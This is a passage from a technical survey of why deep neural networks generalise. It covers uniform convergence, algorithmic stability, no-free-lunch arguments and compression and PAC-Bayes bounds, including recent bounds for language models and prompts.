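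Test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. The researchers then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points follow the same distribution as the original training set, but the network got every one wrong, even with about 60,000 points. By the same argument as before, no two-sided uniform convergence bound can explain why this network generalises.

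Two-dimensional slices through the input space showed that the boundary between the two answers bulged outwards near a training point, so the matching point on the other sphere fell on the wrong side. Near fresh points, the boundary usually ran correctly between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities would rarely affect fresh inputs, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

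The result depends on the experiment's settings. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network made no errors on either the test points or the moved points, so the argument did not apply. The argument also weakens if the network is too small for its training set. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the effect, but not how much of the looseness of the bounds on MNIST or CIFAR-10 comes from it.

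### Attempts to rescue uniform convergence

The classifiers in these examples do worse on an altered training set than on fresh data, which is the opposite of overfitting. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far the population error can exceed the training error, would therefore be enough to rule out overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not cover such bounds, but point out that existing proof techniques control both directions. They argue that this is true even of PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form.

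Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept the two-sided bound but applied it to a different classifier. They replace the trained classifier h with a surrogate Q that behaves similarly but retains less information about the training set. The gap for h then splits exactly into three parts:

gap(h) = [population error of h − population error of Q] + gap(Q) + [training error of Q − training error of h]

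Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, and other arguments can deal with the rest.

They tried this on a simplified version of Nagarajan and Kolter's problem. The inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is right on every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training input. These strings almost never come up by chance, but they make two-sided uniform convergence fail.

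The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random each time it classifies a string, so it rarely misclassifies any particular opposite string. With 100 training strings of 100 bits each, discarding 20 bits is enough for the paper's theorem to limit the original classifier's expected gap to about 0.0014.

One of Nagarajan and Kolter's objections was that deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier gives a simpler classifier with a good bound, but does not explain why the original generalises. The three-part formula answers this by connecting the two classifiers. However, choosing a useful surrogate requires knowing what the learner has memorised harmlessly. Negrea and colleagues point out that the formula becomes a tautology if the surrogate discards all or none of what was learned. They found good surrogates for the linear classifier problem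 and for a form of linear regression, but neither involves a trained neural network.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) instead considers only predictors that fit the training data exactly. It studies linear regression with a few useful input features and a huge number of junk features with very small values. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy training label, which gradient descent also finds when started from zero. The junk features absorb the noise in the labels but barely affect predictions on fresh inputs. As the number of training examples n grows, the squared error on fresh inputs approaches the variance of the label noise, σ², which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve.

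Ordinary bounds cannot show this. Among all weight vectors whose norm is at most that of the learner's, the largest gap grows without limit. Considering only the vectors that the learner typically produces does not help enough, because reversing the junk features still leaves a two-sided gap of at least 3σ². For example, if there are no useful features, a predictor that fits the labels y on the reversed inputs outputs −y on the original ones. Its squared error there is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its population error is σ².

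But this predictor does not fit the original training set, so a bound that covers only exact fits need not cover it. Zhou and colleagues proved that a bound covering only exact fits with weight vectors of limited length is tight enough to show that the learner's error approaches σ². Neither condition is enough alone, since some short vectors and some exact fits predict badly. Restricting a bound to exact fits is an old idea that also gave the tighter finite-class bound for networks that make no training errors.

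Their result also shows that a growing norm need not ruin a bound. In this problem the weights get longer as n increases, but their squared length times the squared length of a typical input, divided by n, approaches σ². A bound equal to this quantity would be perfect, but even a factor of two would stop it from showing that the error approaches its minimum. In a 2019 talk, Mikhail Belkin had said of uniform bounds with sufficiently precise constants that there was "no reason they should exist". Zhou and colleagues found one, but for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where they could calculate the constant exactly.

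### Algorithmic stability

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability, meaning how little a learner depends on any single training example, as an alternative to uniform convergence. Theorists had already used stability to study learners such as nearest neighbours, whose hypothesis classes have infinite VC dimension.

Suppose one network trains on n examples, and a second trains on the same examples except that a fresh one replaces example i. Example i is then fresh to the second network, so that network's average error on it is the population error, while the first network's average error on it is the training error. The expected generalisation gap therefore equals the average increase in error on an example when another replaces it in the training set. If replacing one training example can never raise the error on any input by more than β, the expected gap is at most β.

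In the linear example with 100 training points, replacing a training point lowers its margin from about 1.5 to about 0.5. The classifier still labels the point correctly, so the expected gap is close to zero. Stability therefore succeeds on average where two-sided uniform convergence fails. But an input made by reversing the noise in a training point has a margin of about −0.5, which rises to about 0.5 when the original point is replaced. Replacing one example can therefore change the error on this input from 1 to 0, so β is 1 and the worst-case guarantee is vacuous.

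The same problem arises for deep networks, because a worst-case bound such as Hardt and Recht's must also hold for random labels. A network that fits randomly labelled examples gets about 90% of them wrong when they are left out of the training set.

Average stability avoids the problem but explains little by itself. By the swap argument, Inception's 14% chance of misclassifying a left-out CIFAR-10 image must equal its generalisation gap, so measuring average stability is another way to measure the gap. An explanation would have to derive the 14% from how gradient descent works and what the images have in common.

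### Do any of the measures predict generalisation?

Even a vacuous bound might be useful if it rose and fell with the test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large study of whether bounds and other measures do this. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, a design widely used for images, and systematically varied the training settings. They compared more than 40 measures, some taken from theoretical bounds and others from earlier experiments. Some looked promising, but others failed in surprising ways.

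A good average correlation can hide systematic failures. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore tested 24 measures derived from that study in many separate environments, each with its own combination of experimental settings. They checked whether each measure correctly predicted the direction in which generalisation changed. Every measure always got the direction wrong in at least one environment. No measure was robust across both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, although some did quite well in 90% of the environments on SVHN alone.

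This is a strict test, and a measure that fails it may still be useful in practice. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, looked for measures of individual layers that engineers could use to adjust training, and reported some that were effective across different networks, datasets and stages of training. But an explanation of generalisation should not reverse its prediction when the width or batch size changes, and later evidence on this point is also discouraging. *Position* (2025) compares measures across three network designs and two image datasets and argues that many of them are fragile.

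Each of these failures could just mean that nobody has found the right measure yet. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) gives a more general reason for doubt: a theorem on the limits of bounds that assume too little about the data and the learner.

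## Must an explanation assume something about the data?

That theorem is related to the simpler no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on unseen cases if we average over every way those cases could turn out. Trained networks do beat chance, so the real world must differ from this average in some way that suits them. It is less obvious that an explanation of generalisation must describe that difference.

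### Eight inputs, five of them seen

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of five inputs and has to predict the other three. Those three have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and all eight are consistent with what the learner has seen. The theorem is that, averaged over the eight labellings, every learner gets half of its predictions wrong.

This is because the learner sees the same five labels in all eight cases, so it makes the same three predictions each time. Each of the three unseen inputs is labelled 0 in four cases and 1 in the other four, so the learner's prediction for it is wrong in exactly four cases. That makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. A learner that chooses its predictions at random has the same average, because every set of predictions it might choose has that average.

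If all five seen labels are 1, predicting 1 for every unseen label is entirely right under one labelling of the rest and entirely wrong under another. The same is true of predicting 0. Counting labellings therefore gives no reason to prefer predicting 1, even though that seems sensible and predicting 0 seems perverse.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the same result for any number of inputs and labels. With ten labels, every learner correctly labels one in ten unseen inputs on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits the best-known version to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, who published it in the 1990s. It also describes a version without averaging, in which every learner has some task on which it probably does badly, although another learner would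 do the task perfectly.

The bounds in the previous sections do not remove the need to assume something about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with functions that map the integers 0 to 18 to integers in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits the same examples and gives 9.

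The function f(x) = x belongs to a small class, the 361 functions of the form ax + b, but the other function belongs to a class of the same size, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Class size is therefore no reason to prefer f(x) = x. The finite-class bound on the generalisation gap is the same for both classes, so the learner cannot use it to work out which one contains a good approximation to the truth. If the learner picks the wrong class, the gap will be small but the training error will usually be large.

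Past experience cannot settle which class to use either, because learning that from past problems is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed function. Every day the creatures are tested on one number, and those that get it wrong die. After three days of tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all agree about those numbers. But if every possible function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number on the fourth day. Evolution can therefore strengthen a useful bias only if the population has some bias from the beginning.

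*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) draws a less sceptical conclusion. In the theorems, a learner takes only data as input, whereas many standard algorithms also require a model, which represents a bias. We can reasonably expect such an algorithm only to do as well as possible relative to the model it receives. This is a good defence of fitting a straight line, but it is less helpful for a network that can fit any labels, because doing as well as possible relative to everything the network can represent guarantees very little about new cases.

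### Rohin Shah's argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion from the random-label experiments. In an online discussion of learning theory, he complained that work on generalisation in neural networks seems to need an assumption about the real world, but that researchers seem reluctant to make one. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The same network, trained by the same procedure, can fit the MNIST digits with either their true labels or random ones.
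2. It predicts the labels of new digits well only if it trained on the true labels.
3. If some set of facts is enough to explain why a network generalises, those facts cannot all hold in a case where it fails to.
4. So a sufficient explanation must include a fact about the data, or about the process that produced it, because nothing else differed between the two cases.

No-free-lunch theorems average over all labellings, and one can object that nobody will ever meet most of them. Shah's argument needs only two, and Zhang and colleagues had already trained networks on both kinds. (Abram Demski replied that infra-Bayesian learning theory does make an assumption of the sort Shah wanted.)

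The argument applies only to methods that can fit random labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak's *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* studies image classifiers that mostly cannot fit them. A network first learns to represent images without labels, and then a simple classifier learns to predict the labels from the representation. When the researchers replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, ordinary networks still reached 100% training accuracy, while the training and test accuracy of the two-stage classifiers fell together.

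Their analysis compares training on clean labels with training on labels of which, say, 5% are wrong. It splits the generalisation gap into three differences in accuracy, always measured against the correct labels:

- training accuracy with clean labels minus training accuracy with noisy ones;
- training accuracy with noisy labels minus accuracy on just the mislabelled examples;
- accuracy on the mislabelled examples minus accuracy on test examples.

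The intermediate terms cancel in the sum. A little noise has little effect on training accuracy, and seeing a wrong label should be no more useful than seeing no label, so most of any large gap must come from memorising the wrong labels. Bansal and colleagues prove that the gap is small if the simple classifier's complexity is less than the number of examples, however complex the representation is.

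For these classifiers, one can explain a small generalisation gap without assuming anything about the labels. But the same explanation would apply to random labels, on which the classifier would do badly in both training and testing. To explain why its population error is low, one must also explain why the true labels are easy to predict from the representation. Shah's conclusion therefore still holds for the population error of these classifiers, though not for their gap.

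### Held-out tests and independent samples

A held-out test might seem to refute Shah. As Kawaguchi and colleagues stress, its guarantee holds regardless of the network's capacity or stability, and it requires no assumption about how images relate to their labels.

A held-out test does not need to assume that the labels are related to the images, because it would detect the relationship if there were one. Random guessing among ten digits would get 98% of 10,000 test images right with a probability below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, so a network that achieves this has almost certainly found some regularity in the labels. But Shah's claim is about explanations, and a held-out score does not explain why the network generalises.

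The guarantee does assume something about the data, namely that examples are sampled independently, but the random-label experiment satisfies the same assumption. Giving every image an independent random label also produces independent draws from a fixed distribution, one in which the label is unrelated to the image. Independent sampling may be necessary for a guarantee, but it cannot explain why one network generalised and the other did not.

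### Can the trained weights replace an assumption?

After training, the two cases differ in their weights as well as their data. The margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses this difference. It holds for every distribution, but its value is smaller for a network trained on true labels. Step 4 of the argument is therefore wrong if taken literally, because an explanation could rely on the weights.

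But a network trained on true labels has different weights from one trained on random labels only because the labels differ. If large margins explain why a network generalises, we still need to explain why training on true labels produces them and training on random labels does not, and that explanation has to mention something about the labels. The objection works better against the claim that every useful bound needs an assumption about the data, because a bound can instead measure the data's effect on the weights.

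*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves a limit on how well such measurements can work. The theorem concerns a class of yes-or-no classifiers with a large VC dimension v, which means the class can label some set of v inputs in every possible way. The theorem assumes that these v inputs are equally likely, that the correct labelling is chosen at random from the 2ᵛ possibilities, and that the training set has n ≤ v/2 examples. An estimator is any formula that estimates the population error from the training set and the trained function. It may use facts about the class, but not about the learner or the distribution.

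Every estimator is then wrong by at least (v − n)/4v, which is 1/8 or more, at least half the time for one of two kinds of learner. One kind outputs the correct labelling, because it happens to favour that labelling whenever the training set allows it. The other outputs a random labelling that fits the training set. (For the random kind, the statement holds up to corrections that vanish as v grows.)

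The eight-input example shows why. Suppose a learner has fitted all five seen labels. If it outputs the correct labelling, its population error is 0. If it outputs a random labelling that fits, it gets half of the three unseen inputs wrong on average, so its error averages 3/16. Since every labelling that fits the data is equally likely to be the correct one, each combination of training set and learned function occurs equally often with either learner, and no formula computed from them can distinguish the two. The best compromise is to estimate 3/32, which is wrong by 3/32 on average in both cases. This is the value of (v − n)/4v for v = 8 and n = 5.

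An upper bound that holds for every distribution has to be large enough for a learner that guesses, which makes it loose for a learner that is right. The paper argues that this applies to VC, Rademacher, norm and margin bounds, and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, though it acknowledges that others may disagree about which bounds the theorem covers. The theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for any particular network. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, it gives equal weight to every labelling, and most labellings look nothing like those of real photographs.

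Knowing which learner produced a function sometimes helps in estimating the function's true error. If the learner always outputs the same function, for example, then by Hoeffding's inequality the training error is an excellent estimate. But a further theorem shows a trade-off between learning well and knowing that one has done so. If a learner does well on some set of functions, and training sets from those functions often look like training sets from others, then no estimator can be accurate for that learner on all distributions, even with a complete description of how the learner works.

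For example, let each input be a list of 20 whole numbers from 0 to 10, and let the label be a weighted sum of those numbers modulo 11. Two different sets of weights give the same label on exactly one input in 11, so a learner that outputs such a function has a population error of either 0 or 10/11. With 19 or fewer examples, several sets of weights can fit, and the learner chooses from a favoured family whenever one of its members fits. For every estimator of the population error, there is a distribution on which, more than 40% of the time, the estimate is off by at least 5/11. By comparison, choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin toss would be wrong half the time. The example is artificial, but networks can represent such functions when the inputs contain only 0s and 1s, and some specially designed networks can learn them.

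*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* suggests two ways to make a tight bound possible. A theorist can specify the distributions on which the bound is supposed to be tight, or assume something about the learner that prevents it from learning the troublesome sets of functions. The paper argues that some successful bounds already depend on unstated assumptions of this sort. For instance, one of the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for MNIST is small only if gradient descent tends to find a flat region of low training error near its starting point.

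### Real labels are far from random

Goldblum and colleagues object to the assumption in no-free-lunch arguments that all labellings are equally likely. Under this assumption, someone who has seen a million 1s in a row should still think 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. They argue that real data are highly structured, that different kinds of real data share much of this structure, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should therefore play no part in choosing how to build learners.

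They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For labels, they use the length of the shortest program that produces the labels when given the inputs. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any classifier gives an upper limit. If the classifier assigns probability p to an image's correct label, a standard coding method can record that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The upper limit is the sum of these bits over all the images, plus the length of the classifier's own description.

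The CIFAR-10 training labels take about 166,000 bits to write down directly. With a classifier that gives every correct label a probability of 0.8, they take about 16,000. This classifier compresses the labels if its own description is shorter than the 150,000 bits saved. The code for Goldblum and colleagues' own networks and decoder came to about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, not counting the compressed weights. Using trained networks, they compressed the labels to well below their direct length for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tables of non-image data they tried.

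Random labels do not compress in this way, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sets of labels. The probability that random labels can be compressed by even 20 bits is less than one in 250,000. Goldblum and colleagues derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. On random labels, a classifier can do much better than guessing only if describing it takes about as many bits as it saves on the labels. The small Inception network could fit 50,000 random labels because its weights hold 53 million bits, but any network of fixed size would do little better than guessing if there were enough random labels.

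In an appendix they also compress the inputs of some datasets. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 when they shuffled it first. This is strong evidence that text has structure, but it doesn't bear on Shah's argument. His two cases use the same images, so only structure in the relation between images and labels can distinguish them.

This objection supports Shah because its reason for disregarding the average over all labellings, though good, is itself a claim about real data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses that claim to explain how one network can generalise on many problems. It argues that networks can represent many functions but are biased towards simple ones, and that real data are simple too. Whether compression bounds turn this idea into an explanation of real networks' accuracy is a separate question.

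The main difficulty is defining "simple". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the language. One can present any preference among functions as a preference for simple ones by inventing a language with short names for the preferred ones. They therefore measure length relative to the information a learner already has. For somebody who has memorised *Hamlet*, the phrase "Text of Hamlet" specifies the whole play. They prove that no predictor can beat an idealised learner based on this measure except by having information about the data built in. But no computer can run this learner, and they describe the evidence that modern AI systems resemble it as preliminary.

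The choice of language matters less for the measurements on CIFAR-10, because Python wasn't designed to describe the labels of these photographs. A bigger problem is that experimenters normally generate random labels with a short program, which gives the labels low Kolmogorov complexity even though no network will find the program. Low complexity is therefore not enough for generalisation. The true labels differ from these random ones because a learner can find a short description of them.

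### What makes an assumption non-circular?

An assumption such as "the labels are of a kind that this network learns to predict" would satisfy Shah but explain nothing. The assumption should therefore not refer to the network's success. Researchers should also be able to measure whether it holds, since otherwise it could be adjusted to fit any result. It must be true of real data, or the theorem will not apply to the networks that need explaining. It must also be false of random labels, because otherwise, by Shah's argument, it cannot account for the difference.

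Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, offer a useful test case because they state their assumption openly. They consider yes-or-no questions and networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. They assume that some network of width W₀ answers correctly on every input, with an output at least c away from zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any network of greater width W that minimises the training loss has a population error of at most the order of

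W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)√[ln(4d)] / (c√n) + √[ln(2/δ)/n]

where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each input. (This is the version for ReLU units.)

Unlike a VC bound, this bound does not get worse as the network gets wider. A wide network can contain many copies of the narrow one, and adding up their outputs increases the margins in proportion to W. The network's capacity to fit noise also grows in proportion to W, so the two effects cancel.

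The assumption is only that a suitable narrow network exists, not that training succeeds. Random labels on a large collection of images violate it unless W₀ is very large, since a narrow network has too few weights to store the labels. Yu and colleagues also prove that for some distributions, every network that minimises the training loss generalises poorly if the number of examples is below the order of W₀.

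It does less well on the other two criteria. Real data probably satisfy the assumption only approximately, since some handwritten digits are ambiguous. W₀ can't be measured directly, because that would require checking a network on every possible input. The bound is also far too loose to be useful. For a yes-or-no question about the 60,000 MNIST training digits, its middle term is more than 9 even if W₀ is 1, before multiplying by a constant the formula omits.

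Simpler assumptions can meet all four criteria. For example, one could measure how often an image has the same label as its nearest neighbour in the dataset. This doesn't require a network, and the fraction would be high for MNIST digits but only about one in ten for random labels. However, someone would still have to derive a network's test error from it. That derivation must take into account the network as well as the data, because Inception did far better than the plain networks on the same CIFAR-10 images and labels.

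## Do compression and PAC-Bayes bounds explain generalisation?

If the true labels of photographs have a short description and random labels do not, a bound based on description length should be small for true labels and large for random ones. Theorists have known how to prove such bounds for decades, and since 2017 they have used them to guarantee error rates below 100% for real networks.

### Longer descriptions get weaker guarantees

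The finite-class bound gives every function an equal share of the tolerated failure probability δ. We can instead give each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the guarantee for h fail with probability P(h)δ.

The proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* otherwise follows the one for a finite class. Setting Hoeffding's one-sided limit, exp(−2nt²), equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each function its own margin of error. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

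gap ≤ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. The term ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, so the class can be infinite, and the bound is tight for functions with large weights however many others there are. The weighting P is called a prior, but it need not express anybody's beliefs or match how the network learns. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

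Any method of writing functions as strings of bits provides a prior. If no description is the beginning of another, we can give a function with an L-bit description the weight 2^(−L), and the weights add up to at most 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) is L ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. For a network stored in a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for marking where the file ends. The network's design adds nothing if the theorist fixes it in advance.

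If we ignore the small term for δ, a network trained on 50,000 images that we can describe in 10,000 bits has a gap of at most √(6,931/100,000), or about 0.26. The bound is much larger for a network that has memorised random labels from ten categories. Anyone with the images and the network can recover the labels, so describing the network must take about as many bits as describing the labels, which is 166,000. This gives a bound of 1.07, and the bound should be large because the true gap is 0.90.

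The same network design can therefore get a useful guarantee after training on true labels and none after training on random ones. But the bound guarantees the small Inception network's actual gap of 0.14 only if the trained network can be described in at most about 2,800 bits, or just 350 bytes.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Describing one exact setting of the weights wastes bits if many nearby settings work equally well. A PAC-Bayes bound avoids this by covering a probability distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. To classify an image, one draws a network at random from Q and uses its answer. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard form of the theorem, due to David McAllester and tightened by Andreas Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

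average population error ≤ average training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It measures how far Q has moved from the prior P, which must again be fixed before seeing the data.

Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values and the prior gives them equal probability. Specifying one value takes 10 bits. If any of 256 neighbouring values would keep the training error as low, Q can be spread evenly over them, and its divergence from the prior is log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits. For a million such weights, the total falls from 10 million bits to 2 million. A network is said to lie in a flat region if its weights can change a lot without raising the training error, and flat regions allow smaller divergences.

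The proof has four steps:

1. For one fixed network, the average of exp(2n × gap²) over possible training sets is at most 2√n. This is a sharper relative of Hoeffding's inequality.
2. The prior does not depend on the training set, so the same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, there is then a probability of at least 1 − δ that the average over P for the actual training set is at most 2√n/δ.
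3. For any quantity f, its average over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over P. Taking f to be 2n × gap² limits the average squared gap over Q.
4. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, which gives the theorem.

If Q puts all its probability on one network, the divergence becomes ln(1/P(h)) and the bound nearly reduces to the countable-hypothesis bound. Another useful choice of Q is the prior restricted to networks that fit every training label. The divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits them all. On random labels from ten categories, p is typically at most about 10^(−50,000).

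The PAC-Bayes theorem has many variants. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for example, uses one that gave tighter bounds in its experiments than the alternatives.

### From MNIST to ImageNet

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound to get non-vacuous guarantees for networks trained on MNIST. They searched for a distribution over the weights that made the bound small, so the guarantees apply to randomised networks rather than the ones ordinary training produced. The same method correctly gave vacuous bounds for noisy labels.

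*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) introduced a simpler method, which compresses a trained network with standard tools and uses the compressed size in the bound. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for modern convolutional networks. The bounds apply to the compressed network, and they also use the fact that its predictions change little when its weights are slightly perturbed.

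*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, builds compression into training. The method adjusts a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to all the weights. It then rounds those numbers to a few levels. The matrix and the starting weights are chosen in advance, so only the short list adds to the compressed size. A thousand numbers with four levels each take 2,000 bits, however many weights the network has.

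"PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" proves, with at least 95% confidence, that a compressed network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways in which networks generalise. How much such a bound explains depends partly on the prior, because a theorist can train the prior on some of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

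### Guarantees for the original network

All these guarantees cover a compressed or randomised network. Bazinet and colleagues extended them to the original network. They first prove a bound for a simpler surrogate, then count how often the two networks disagree on images that neither has seen, which does not require labels. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement.

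The main experiment used a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 5.84% of the test images. The table gives errors and bounds in percent, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Bound for surrogate | Bound for original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 14.95 | 20.15 | 35.06 |
| Randomised network (PAC-Bayes) | 11.33 | 14.04 | 28.13 |

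The 28% bound is far tighter than a norm-based bound for the same network, which came to 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. But both surrogates had already trained on part of the data, half for the compressed network and 60% or 70% for the randomised one, and the bounds measure only the changes after that. The compressed network's later changes fit in 0.03 kilobytes, or about 240 bits. The randomised network's divergence was 1.62 nats, or about 2.3 bits.

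Hardly any learning can fit into 2 bits, so the network learned almost everything beforehand, and the remaining images mostly served to test it. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that the best bounds came from compressed networks that improved little or not at all after the early training. Their tightest bound, 17.36%, used a surrogate trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the rest, which is a held-out test. These bounds are valid guarantees, but they provide little evidence that compressibility explains why the network generalises.

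Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a bound that needs neither compression nor a surrogate. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error an amount that depends on how the training images are spread among the regions. They report bounds for 30 networks trained on the 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs. For one large network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound is between 30.0% and 40.1%, depending on how they choose the regions.

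These figures cannot be relied on. With randomly placed regions, the amount added is 36.65 percentage points for every one of the 30 networks, and the theorem allows the model to depend on the training set in any way at all. Consider the nearest-neighbour rule with random labels from 1,000 categories. Its training error is 0, so the theorem would limit its population error to about 37% with at least 95% confidence. Its actual population error is 99.9%. Random labels do not change the regions, which depend only on the images, so the theorem must be wrong as stated or lack a necessary condition. (Bazinet and colleagues also tried this bound on CIFAR-10 and got 90.58%, slightly worse than guessing.)

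### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode the actual next token using these probabilities. The theorems above require a loss with an upper limit, but this loss has none, because the model may give the actual next token a probability close to zero.

Lotfi and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss then cannot exceed log₂(V/α). If V is 50,000 and α is 0.1, the limit is about 19 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound is informative only if it is below that. Than and Phan report that this work gave non-vacuous bounds for versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 that Lotfi and colleagues had modified by compression, rounding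 or further training.

Rounding works less well for large models because, even at four bits per weight, the file grows with the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a more compact code based on training data that models generate themselves. Across models trained for one pass over 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the measured test loss improve with model size. Bounds from rounded weights are competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. The new bounds apply to student models that learn from another model's output, whereas the test losses come from models trained normally on real text.

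VC bounds loosen as a network grows, so a bound that tightens with size is an important advance. It shows that describing what a model has learned can take fewer bits even as the number of weights rises.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the language model unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound depends on how many features the data activate, and for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B it becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 held-out samples. Because both networks are fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. They admit that it would give a tighter bound, but say it would offer no insight into the model's structure. The term for the number of features is therefore unnecessary,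 and including it does not show that this number is why the model generalises.

Other researchers keep the language model fixed and apply the bound only to what they add to it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, do this for a prompt, the written instruction given to a model. They searched for a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, and used the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt as the prior. With only 160 examples, their best prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had a test error of 11.2% and an error bound of 46.8%. The bound is barely useful, because guessing would be wrong half the time.

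The experiment does show how much a good prior helps. The best result came when the model that defined the prior was told that the prompt was for classifying hate speech, which made suitable prompts more probable. Without this context, the best bound was 88.2%. A long prompt chosen only for its accuracy on the training examples had a lower training error than the short one, 8.7% against 13.1%, but a higher test error, 14.1%. It was also far less probable under the prior, so its bound was 163%, and still 95.3% after the bounds were adjusted to compare all the prompts on 160 examples.

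The largest recent example of this approach concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then trained a student to imitate it while changing only a few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's performance, and its changes were on average 14,796 times as compressible as the teacher's.

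The bound covers only the student's changes to the fixed base model, not the teacher or what the base model had already learned. The training sets ranged from 438,908 general-knowledge questions to 2,544,390 database queries, with the mathematics and programming sets in between. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy on the training problems, and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy.

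In every area except database queries, the penalty for the size of the changes was 7 or 8 points. Under the formula, a penalty of that size means the changes fit in fewer than 10,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. So a kilobyte of changes can greatly improve a model on new problems of the same kind, which is informative about this stage of training. But the changes work only in combination with the base model's 4 billion parameters, and the bound does not explain how those parameters came to be useful.

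### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

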